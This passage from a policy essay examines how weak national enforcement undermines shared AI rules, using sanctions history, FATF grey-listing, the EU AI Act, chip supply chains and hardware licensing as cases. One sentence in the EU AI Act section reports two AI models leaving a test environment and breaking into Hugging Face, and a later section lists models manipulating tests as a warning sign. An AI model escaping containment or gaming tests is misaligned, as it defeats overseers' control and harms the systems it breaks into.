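| Effort with the penalty | 6 | 3.3 |
| Penalty paid | 0 | 10.7 |
| Net benefit without the penalty | 2 | 6 |
| Net benefit with the penalty | −6 | −7.3 |

C complies fully. The other state values safety more than C does but ends up worse off, and its shortfall keeps everyone's safety at 3.3. Bringing that state to 6 would take a penalty of 12 per unit. A state that cannot do more, perhaps because militias run its ports, would incur the full penalty and enforce no better.

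The penalty needed also depends on the chance of detection. C loses 8 by moving from 2 to 6, so if detection were certain, a penalty of slightly more than 8 would persuade it to move. If others had only a 25% chance of noticing that C was still at 2, the penalty would have to exceed 32. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that 25% of chip diversion is detected, so penalties for ignoring smuggling may also need to be several times larger than the profits.

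### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In the most famous case of a penalty for weak export controls, the weak enforcers were Japan and Norway, both rich American allies. In 1983 and 1984, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union eight computer-controlled milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, an arms company owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the control computers. COCOM, the Western export-control group, banned such sales, but Toshiba Machine obtained its licences by describing the machines as a simpler model.

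A former employee of a Japanese trading company involved in the deal reported it to COCOM in late 1985. Japan's trade ministry asked Toshiba Machine about the report and accepted the company's denial. The ministry took the matter seriously only in 1987, after American officials produced more evidence.

Members of Congress then smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban Toshiba's products. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned the next day. The law Congress passed in 1988 was milder. It banned imports from Toshiba Machine and US government purchases from its parent company, both for three years, and imposed similar measures on Kongsberg.

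By then Japan had tightened its enforcement. In 1987 it raised the maximum prison term for illegal exports from three years to five, allowed export bans of up to three years instead of one, and hired many more licensing officials. A Japanese court later fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $16,000, and gave two managers suspended sentences, penalties that evidently worried Toshiba far less than the prospect of losing access to the American market.

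Japan could afford to hire more officials whenever its government chose to, so it resembled C more than the state with costly enforcement. It also depended on the United States for its defence and much of its export income, which left it more exposed to pressure from a single partner than most countries are. The penalty was also selective. Norwegian police found that firms in several other Western European countries had sold the Soviet Union similar equipment, but those firms' governments faced far less anger.

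### Re-exports to Russia

Threats against firms and banks can work even if their government refuses to cooperate. Secondary sanctions are penalties on third-country firms or banks that deal with a sanctioned party. Governments resort to them because third countries can undermine ordinary sanctions. In *Busted Sanctions* (2015), a study of half a century of American sanctions, the political scientist Bryan Early showed that sanctions were more likely to fail when third countries increased their trade with the target. Many of these countries were American allies, whose firms saw a profit and whose governments expected Washington to forgive them. Early's main example is the United Arab Emirates, where traders in Dubai supplied Iran with goods that Americans could not sell it directly.

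The same thing happened after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Western governments banned many exports to Russia, but Turkey, the Emirates and most of Russia's neighbours did not. The Emirates' exports of electronic parts to Russia rose about sevenfold in 2022, to nearly $283 million, according to Russian customs data. The Financial Times found that Turkey's exports of 45 militarily useful goods to Russia and five nearby countries reached $158 million in the first nine months of 2023, three times as much as a year earlier.

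These increases were large for the countries involved but small compared with what Russia had lost. Maxim Chupilkin, Beata Javorcik and Alexander Plekhanov of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development found that Western exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose most in goods that firms could no longer send to Russia, but that the extra trade replaced only a small part of the direct exports. China replaced much more. By 2023, Russia's imports of goods found in its weapons were only about 10% below their pre-invasion level, according to the Kyiv School of Economics.

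On 22 December 2023, President Biden signed an order allowing the US Treasury to cut foreign banks off from the American financial system if they handled significant payments for Russia's military industry. This applied even to payments that involved no dollars and no Americans. Turkey had not joined the sanctions, but its exports to Russia in the first quarter of 2024 were about a third lower than a year earlier. Nathaniel Sher of the Carnegie Endowment calculated that China's exports to Russia of the goods Western governments most wanted to stop fell from more than $600 million in December 2023 to a little over $300 million a month the following spring. December was unusually high, so this comparison exaggerates the effect, but the timing and the banks' warnings to customers suggest that the threat to banks caused much of the fall.

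The trade continued, but Russian buyers turned to middlemen and small regional banks with no American business to lose, and they paid more. The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies estimated in 2025 that the price of export-controlled Chinese goods sold to Russia had risen by 87% since 2021, compared with 9% for similar goods sold elsewhere. Smuggled AI chips carry a comparable premium in China.

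In February 2026 the European Commission proposed to stop sales of computer-controlled machine tools and radios to countries where they were likely to be re-exported to Russia. Like the American chip rule of November 2026, this would restrict a country's honest buyers as well as its smugglers.

### The grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) puts pressure on governments by publishing a list. The G7 created FATF in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it now also sets standards against terrorist financing. It has 40 members and, according to FATF (2026), a wider network that covers more than 200 jurisdictions.

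In a mutual evaluation, officials from other countries assess whether a country has the required laws and whether those laws work. A country with too many failing grades gets some time to improve. If it does too little, FATF places it under "increased monitoring", better known as the grey list, and agrees an action plan with its government. The country leaves the list after inspectors visit and confirm the changes. The black list contains only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

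Grey-listing carries no formal penalty, but in *The Bankers' Blacklist* the political scientist Julia Morse explains how it becomes expensive. Regulators fine banks that fail to screen risky customers, and one fine exceeded $1 billion. Since banks have no agreed way to measure a country's risk, many use the list. Payments involving a listed country become slower and cost more, and some foreign banks leave. The country's own banks, which seldom ask for stricter laws, then press their government to pass them.

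Researchers disagree about how much money listed countries lose. Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) presents the market explanation and reports a fall of roughly 16% in banks' cross-border liabilities. In *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020) pointed out that missing data had cut Morse's sample from 47 listed countries to 10. When they included all 47, the effect disappeared. But they had to drop the controls for other economic influences to do this, so their result casts doubt on Morse's estimate without showing that the true effect is zero.

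A newer study, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), supports Morse's explanation but finds a modest effect. It looked for sudden changes around the date of each listing and found that banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, mainly in emerging and developing economies. For a country that produces $50 billion a quarter, that is $650 million to $1.3 billion. The estimate is much lower than the 7.6% of GDP that White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing* quotes from earlier research, and it deliberately leaves out money that had already moved in anticipation of a listing.

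Morse found that almost all the countries FATF listed had a strong law against terrorist financing within five years, compared with about 25% of unlisted countries. In 2009, before the current list began, none of the countries it later listed had such a law, while about 20% of the others did. The comparison is imperfect because FATF chose which countries to list and gave them detailed advice. But countries where cross-border banking mattered most complied fastest, as expected if the financial pressure was working. Germany and Brazil, which FATF did not list, were slower than many listed countries.

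### Who is on the list

FATF's 19 June 2026 list of countries under increased monitoring had 22 names (FATF, 2026). FATF added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq that day and removed Algeria and Namibia. On 30 October it removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco (Newsroom America, *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List*, 2026). All four had carried out most of their action plans by June, so the prospect of getting off the list seems to keep some governments working on their plans.

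Several other countries resemble the state in the model for which enforcement is costly. Haiti has been on FATF's list since June 2021, and all its deadlines have passed. FATF credits its government with continued progress despite the country's security crisis. More financial pressure seems unlikely to achieve much when the government struggles to control its capital city. Syria and Yemen completed their action plans in 2014 but are still listed twelve years later, because it has been too dangerous for inspectors to visit.

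Vietnam's problem looks more like unwillingness. Its deadlines expired in May 2025, and in June 2026 it still had ten items to complete, including basic rules for digital currencies. FATF warned it in October about slow reform, according to The Star's *Vietnam remains on FATF 'grey list' of increased monitoring for financial crimes* (2026). Vietnam's economy has grown quickly while on the list, so listing may do too little economic harm to change its government's priorities.

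FATF says that its standards do not call for cutting off whole groups of customers, but it does not control the banks. Morse says that Vanuatu and Nauru lost all their foreign banking links for a time, and that Caribbean countries once served by four or five international banks may now have only one. Much of the harm falls on people who depend on money from relatives abroad. Lagarda and Verastegui estimate that only 40–70% of the lost inflows return after a country leaves the list.

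### The shell-company experiment

A new law may not change what firms do. Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*, notes that 96% of states at least largely comply with the requirement to make money laundering a crime. Yet banks often fail to screen their customers properly, and some of the worst are in wealthy countries.

Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested actual behaviour by trying to buy anonymous shell companies, which international rules forbid. A shell company has no real business but can own property and hold a bank account. If the firm that sells it does not check the buyer's identity, the police may never find out who controls it. In 2010 and 2011, the researchers posed as consultants from various countries and sent 7,146 requests to almost 3,800 firms, asking what a company would cost and which identity documents they would need (Findley, Gullo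 and colleagues, 2022, *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*).

Of the firms that answered, 22% asked for no identification. A buyer would have had to approach more than 25 firms in tax havens to get such an offer, but only about 12 in developing countries and about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In the United States, 274 of the 660 replies offered an untraceable company. Most American firms ignored the email, so about 9% of all requests there succeeded, close to the worldwide rate. The result is still embarrassing for a government that had pressed other countries to adopt the rule.

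Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Global Shell Games* attributes the tax havens' good record to international pressure since the late 1990s. This is some of the best evidence that penalties can change practice as well as law. *Anonymous shell companies*, by Allred, Findley and colleagues, adds that firms in tax havens responded when a request mentioned international law. But the experiment did not randomly assign the pressure, and firms in tax havens may also have known the rules better because they specialise in foreign customers.

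When the researchers repeated the test in 2020 and 2021, a buyer needed about 10 approaches worldwide, compared with 11 a decade earlier. Many countries had tightened their laws in between. The samples differed, so the drop may not mean that practice got worse, but there was no sign of improvement.

The effect on crime is even less certain. Morse reports that countries with comprehensive laws on terrorist financing later had fewer attacks, but warns that the laws may not be the cause. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* found in preliminary work that terrorism was still increasing in countries three years after they were listed. A list of countries with weak AI enforcement could similarly lead to many new laws without anyone knowing whether the list had prevented a dangerous training run.

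FATF has never grey-listed a G7 country. The June 2026 list included rich places such as Kuwait and Monaco, but no major economy. This kind of pressure seems to work best on small financial centres that need foreign banks, which may not be where most dirty money passes through.

### Certifying countries for AI

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar system for AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). A new international organisation would set standards and certify countries, not individual companies, after checking that their governments enforced the standards. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export AI chips and other specialised inputs to those countries. A government would then have a commercial reason to pass the inspection even if it cared little about AI safety.

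Civil aviation already works partly this way. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether foreign governments supervise their airlines to international standards. If a government fails, its airlines can keep their existing flights to the US but cannot add new ones. India failed in January 2014 and regained its rating in April 2015, after approving 75 more full-time inspectors. Malaysia failed in November 2019, partly for lack of trained staff, and took almost three years to regain its rating, a period in which the pandemic shut down most air travel. A penalty can therefore lead a government to pay for more capacity if it has the money and can find people with the missing skills, but Haiti is short of both.

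The import ban would be much harder to apply to AI than to flights. An aircraft has a registered nationality, but a customs officer cannot tell whether a shirt's designer used an uncertified model. As companies in every industry adopt AI, a strict ban would cover nearly all trade, while a ban limited to AI services would miss most products that depend on AI. Export restrictions on chips are more practical because chips are easier to identify.

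Morse's article suggests that a public rating works only if the rater is credible and the countries it rates compete for resources that markets provide. Countries do compete for chips and data-centre investment, which markets provide, but no organisation is yet a credible rater for AI. If the United States alone decided who passed, other governments would suspect it of rewarding its friends, and the Emirates' exemption from chip licences gives them grounds for that suspicion.

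### A pact between rivals

Certification would be hardest to enforce against the United States and China, the countries that matter most for frontier training. Shlomit Wagman, who led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority and chaired FATF's risk group, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that the two can still reach an agreement. Under her proposal, they would agree in advance on warning signs rather than on a speed limit for AI or shared values. These signs could include AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models trying to manipulate tests, or an unusual jump in the use of compute. If the signs showed that dangerous abilities were approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified work would slow or pause.

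Wagman accepts that verification will never be perfect, but she wants detection to be likely enough, and the penalty large enough, that both governments prefer to comply. As for C, the calculation multiplies the chance of detection by the penalty. The proposal has an advantage over a fixed compute threshold because the parties would not have to give up anything until the warning signs appeared. But some of the signs are visible only inside a laboratory, and a government that noticed one first would have a strong reason not to report it.

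It is also unclear what penalty the United States or China would fear. When the United States extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies in September 2025, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that Western manufacturers need. Both governments suspended these measures that November. Unlike a bank regulator in Vanuatu, either government can retaliate, so neither can seriously harm the other without suffering serious harm itself.

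Between two rival states, the most credible penalty may be that if one stops complying, the other does too. In the weakest-link model, this happens without any court or sanction. It would deter a government that feared an uncontrolled race, but not one that expected to win the race before its rival noticed. It would also expose every other country to the resulting danger.

### Loss of chip supply

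For smaller countries, losing access to American chips is probably the strongest penalty available. Under the November 2026 rule, countries that tolerate evasion risk this penalty, and Malaysia announced its review of re-exports on the day the rule took effect. News reports about Megaspeed may also have prompted the review, but few governments could ignore a threat to such a large source of investment. The stalled financing of Malaysian data centres suggests that lenders react to American threats before their governments do, as Turkey's banks did in 2024.

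FATF gives each listed country a published set of tasks and removes it from the list when it completes them. A penalty for weak enforcement should work the same way. If Malaysia faced the same restrictions whether or not it introduced import licences, they would reduce the number of chips there but give its government no extra reason to enforce. The conditions should also be within the country's power, so Malaysia could be asked to require data centres to name their users but not to guarantee that all smuggling fails.

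The penalty also weakens if the country can buy chips elsewhere. In May 2025 another Malaysian deputy minister announced plans for a national AI system using 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips. Her office withdrew the statement the next day, after the United States reacted sharply. For now, Huawei makes so few advanced chips that the United States can threaten to cut off supplies at relatively little risk. As Chinese production grows, a harsh penalty could drive a country to a supplier that does not ask what the country's data centres are training. The United States would then lose its influence over that country and much of its knowledge of where the country's chips are.

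## Enforcing at points the weakest state does not control

A rule stops depending on the weakest state if someone else can enforce it in that state. Governments that supply AI chips can cut off a country for lax enforcement, but they can also attach the rule to the chips themselves, so that it applies whatever the country's government does. In the weakest-link model, the effort of whoever holds such a control point then replaces the lowest effort in the group.

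Suppose each of the European Union's 27 members had a 1% annual risk of a breach. The chance of a breach somewhere in the Union would be 24%, so a single central enforcer would do better if its own risk were lower than that. If one member's risk were 30% and the others' stayed at 1%, the chance would be 46%, and even a mediocre central enforcer would be an improvement. But a bad central enforcer leaves all 27 countries unprotected.

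### General-purpose models under the EU's AI Act

The European Commission became a central enforcer on 2 August 2026, when it gained powers over general-purpose AI models. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, the Commission's AI Office can now demand technical documents, test a model, order changes, and make a company withdraw the model from the market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company gains nothing by basing itself in the member state with the weakest regulator, because it answers to the Commission wherever it is.

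National authorities enforce most of the Act's other rules, including those for high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants. A company that may sell a product in one member state can generally sell it in all of them, so a lax authority can let a faulty system into the whole market. Governments had to name their authorities, and one contact point each, by 2 August 2025. In March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 member states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Ireland was early, with about 15 authorities by September 2025 (Euronews, 2025). Denmark still had no national supervisor in August 2026, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026).

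The number of authorities that can actually investigate a company is harder to establish. A government may have chosen its authorities without reporting a contact point, and a listed authority may have hardly any staff. *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that officials expected no quick solution to the differences in national structures and capacity. The delay does less harm because the EU has postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, to August 2028. But rules on labelling chatbots and deepfakes already apply.

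The Commission is also short of staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That month OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, reportedly complained that the EU had learned this from a company blog post. The Commission's power also covers only the European market, so it can stop a company from selling a model in Europe but not from training one in Texas.

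### Ireland and the data protection law

The EU had tried a different arrangement for personal data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, a company that operates across Europe deals mainly with the regulator in the country of its European headquarters. For Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok, that country is Ireland. The privacy of several hundred million people therefore depended heavily on one small regulator.

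In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated that the Irish regulator had left 98% of 164 major cross-border cases undecided, a figure the regulator disputed. The regulator had too few staff to supervise some of the world's largest companies, but its government also had a reason not to hurry, since ten companies, mostly multinationals, pay about half of Ireland's corporation tax.

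Other countries' regulators could rarely act on such a case themselves, but they could overrule the Irish decision through a joint board. In December 2020 the Irish regulator proposed to fine WhatsApp €30–50 million for telling users too little about what it did with their data. The board made the regulator reconsider the amount, and in 2021 it fined WhatsApp €225 million. Two years later the regulator did not want to fine Meta for sending Europeans' data to the United States, but the board insisted, and the regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion. The board made enforcement considerably stricter, but it could act only after the Irish regulator had investigated and drafted a decision, which took about two years in WhatsApp's case.

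The AI Act avoids the worst of this problem even where national authorities enforce it. No country's authority takes the lead for the others, so each can act against a high-risk system on its own market even if the company's home regulator does nothing.

### Who supplies the parts of an AI chip

Advanced chip factories need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to the memory. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues think that only two or three of TSMC's plants can make the type of processor that most AI chips use (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial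 Superintelligence*, 2025).

This reverses the weakest-link problem. A country that wants to make its own AI chips needs all of these inputs, so one strict government can stop it. Suppose it needs machines, memory and processors, each from a different country, and each of those countries has a 30% chance of letting a forbidden sale through. It would get all three 2.7% of the time. If it needed a single input that all three countries sold, it would succeed 66% of the time, because any one of them could supply it. The memory market is more like this second case.

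In 2019, under American pressure, the Netherlands did not renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China, and ASML has never delivered one there. Blocking such a sale is a best-shot good, meaning that one supplier's refusal is enough, so each supplier would prefer that another refuse and lose the business. China still accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, mostly from older machines.

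Together, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States could release new AI chips only to data centres that accept inspection. They could also limit production, or halt it at any factory whose output inspectors cannot track. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this technically feasible, but they deliberately leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which would probably be harder to solve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds that concentrating computing power reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial.

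These suppliers would still depend on other states once the chips left the factory. A buyer in Malaysia can resell a finished chip, and without tracking, Malaysian customs officers again have to stop the resale. An embargo also has little immediate effect, because the chips a country already owns remain useful for several years.

### Chinese production

China can make fairly advanced processors without EUV by repeating steps on older machines, which is slower and wastes more chips. Epoch AI's November 2026 estimate for Huawei's Horinger site is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, which suggests how much this holds China back. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones need more power for the same work. The gap may narrow, because Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine,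 though it had not yet produced a working chip.

The suppliers can slow China down, but they cannot enforce a training limit there. China's stock of roughly 2 million H100-equivalents could in theory perform 10^27 FLOP, the highest threshold in the draft treaties, in about two weeks. Many companies own these chips, so nobody could use them all for one training run, but a twentieth of them could reach that threshold in under ten months. A limit on training in China therefore needs the Chinese government's agreement.

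Supplier controls could work on a country that makes no advanced chips, such as Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, as long as that country cannot buy chips elsewhere. If Huawei began to export large numbers of chips, the existing suppliers could no longer enforce the rule alone.

### Chips that need a licence to run

A control inside the chip would keep working after the sale. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a chip that runs only while it has a valid licence from a regulator. The licence is a small file that names the chip and allows it a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace its calculations. The chip checks the regulator's digital signature, records that it has used the licence, counts the cycles and stops when they run out. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in about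 a week. If the regulator learned that the chip had disappeared from its data centre, it would not issue another licence.

An expiring licence is more reliable than a remote off switch. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out that a chip's owner could block a signal to stop, but could not forge a signed permission to continue without the regulator's secret key. Governments that offer chips in exchange for enforcement could also use licences to disable chips they had already delivered.

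Petrie and colleagues propose a more ambitious system, in which a sealed enclosure holds the AI chip and a second processor that checks everything going in and out. This processor could count the operations in a training run and refuse to exceed a limit without a licence. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the system would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

Only some of the components exist. Petrie infers from Nvidia's documentation that the H100 already rejects altered or outdated firmware, the built-in software that would run the licensing system. Chips can also produce signed reports about themselves, which Nvidia's location tool uses. The licensing system and the sealed enclosure are still designs. In 2024 Petrie thought engineers could develop a fairly robust firmware version in six months. But in late 2025 Scher and colleagues knew of no significant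 progress on such mechanisms and expected versions able to resist a skilled government to take another two to five years.

In 2021 Nvidia used software to limit how fast some of its gaming chips could mine cryptocurrency. Within weeks it accidentally released software that removed the limit from one model, and by May 2022 miners had a program that defeated it completely. A licensing system would be simpler, as Petrie notes, because the chip would not have to distinguish mining from other work. But a government trying to break the licensing system would have far more money and skill than the miners.

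A chip's secure memory may have room to record only tens or hundreds of used licences. A chip with room for 100 that needs a new licence every week would run out in less than two years. Longer licences would solve this, but a smuggled chip would then keep working for longer before it stopped.

The weakest-link problem can return at the licensing stage. If any one of ten governments could license a training run, the least careful would set the standard. Suppose each government independently has a 10% chance of approving a dangerous run and a 10% chance of refusing a harmless one for political reasons. Requiring only one signature would let 65% of dangerous runs go ahead, while requiring all ten would block 65% of harmless runs. Requiring seven would stop almost all dangerous runs and block only about 1% of harmless ones. Allies would often decide together, so the real results would be worse,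 but requiring a large majority still seems much better than either extreme.

### How a draft treaty treats states that do not join

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, have drafted a treaty that combines control over the supply of chips with inspection of those in use. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require members to declare every group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents.

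Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips and chipmaking machines to countries outside the agreement. They would also need authorisation to sell those countries any chip made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology, including the main processors in modern phones. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips inside member countries, though Scher and colleagues suggest that members could end these rentals too.

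If an outsider tried to build superintelligence, treaty members could take "Protective Actions" against it, from cyberattacks to military strikes, preferably after sanctions had failed. A member leaving the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment, and it could still be attacked afterwards.

Scher and colleagues justify this by arguing that superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, so a single holdout would be a danger to all. But under international law a treaty cannot impose duties on a state that has not accepted it. Members could promise not to treat each other's strikes as aggression, but that promise would not bind the country they bombed. The draft appeals to the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, but that provision refers to an armed attack, and many governments would deny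 that a training run is one.

The treaty is much less strict with its two leaders, the United States and China. Its Executive Council would begin with only those two countries, decide by consensus, and be able to amend the treaty without the other members' approval. The council would also have to approve every challenge inspection, which follows a suspected breach. Each of the two could therefore veto an inspection of itself or a finding that it had cheated. They would protect themselves against each other mainly through their own intelligence services and the threat to act alone, so the treaty would still depend on the less willing of the two.

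### Whether the controlling governments will use their power well

Control points leave everyone relying on the few governments that hold them, and those governments also want other things. In 2025 the United States relaxed its own chip export controls without being forced to by weak customs enforcement abroad. When it lifted its restriction on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China in July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal on rare earths. The next month Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from such sales. In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 in return for 25%.

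Nuclear suppliers have made a similar exception. After India's 1974 nuclear test, they formed a group to coordinate their export controls. In 2008, at American urging, the group exempted India from its main condition for nuclear trade, although India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

A government that takes safety seriously may also misuse its control. In the three-state example, A would impose a level of 10, which leaves the group no better off in total than when C held everyone at 2. Control by the state keenest on safety can therefore be as bad for the group as control by the least keen, unless the keenest state compensates the others.

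The EU's arrangement does best on consent, because the member states agreed to the AI Act, vote on changes to it, and can challenge the Commission in court. Malaysia had no vote on the American remote-access rule. A supplier could reply that it has a right to choose its customers. That argument is fair for a single sale but less convincing when the customer has no other supplier.

Petrie and colleagues give some reason to think that major powers would keep a hardware agreement. In their simple model, the agreement would be stable if a state that cheated had at most a 75% chance of winning the AI race, if racing carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and if winning was worth less than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. These figures are roughly the break-even point if defeat and catastrophe both count as zero, since 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 is about 1. At those odds, a government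 that valued victory at twice the existing balance would cheat.

Sharing the power to sign licences would make it harder for one government to trade the control away. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that chips could always permit some basic uses without a licence. A country in a trade dispute could then keep running approved models in its hospitals. However, regulators could not easily close any loophole in these permanent permissions.

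Without such guarantees, buyers have good reason to look for other suppliers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20, and Nvidia answered that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any. A government that fears losing its data centres in a quarrel with Washington will want to buy from Huawei or support a chipmaker of its own. Each new supplier outside the agreement would add another state whose enforcement everyone depended on.
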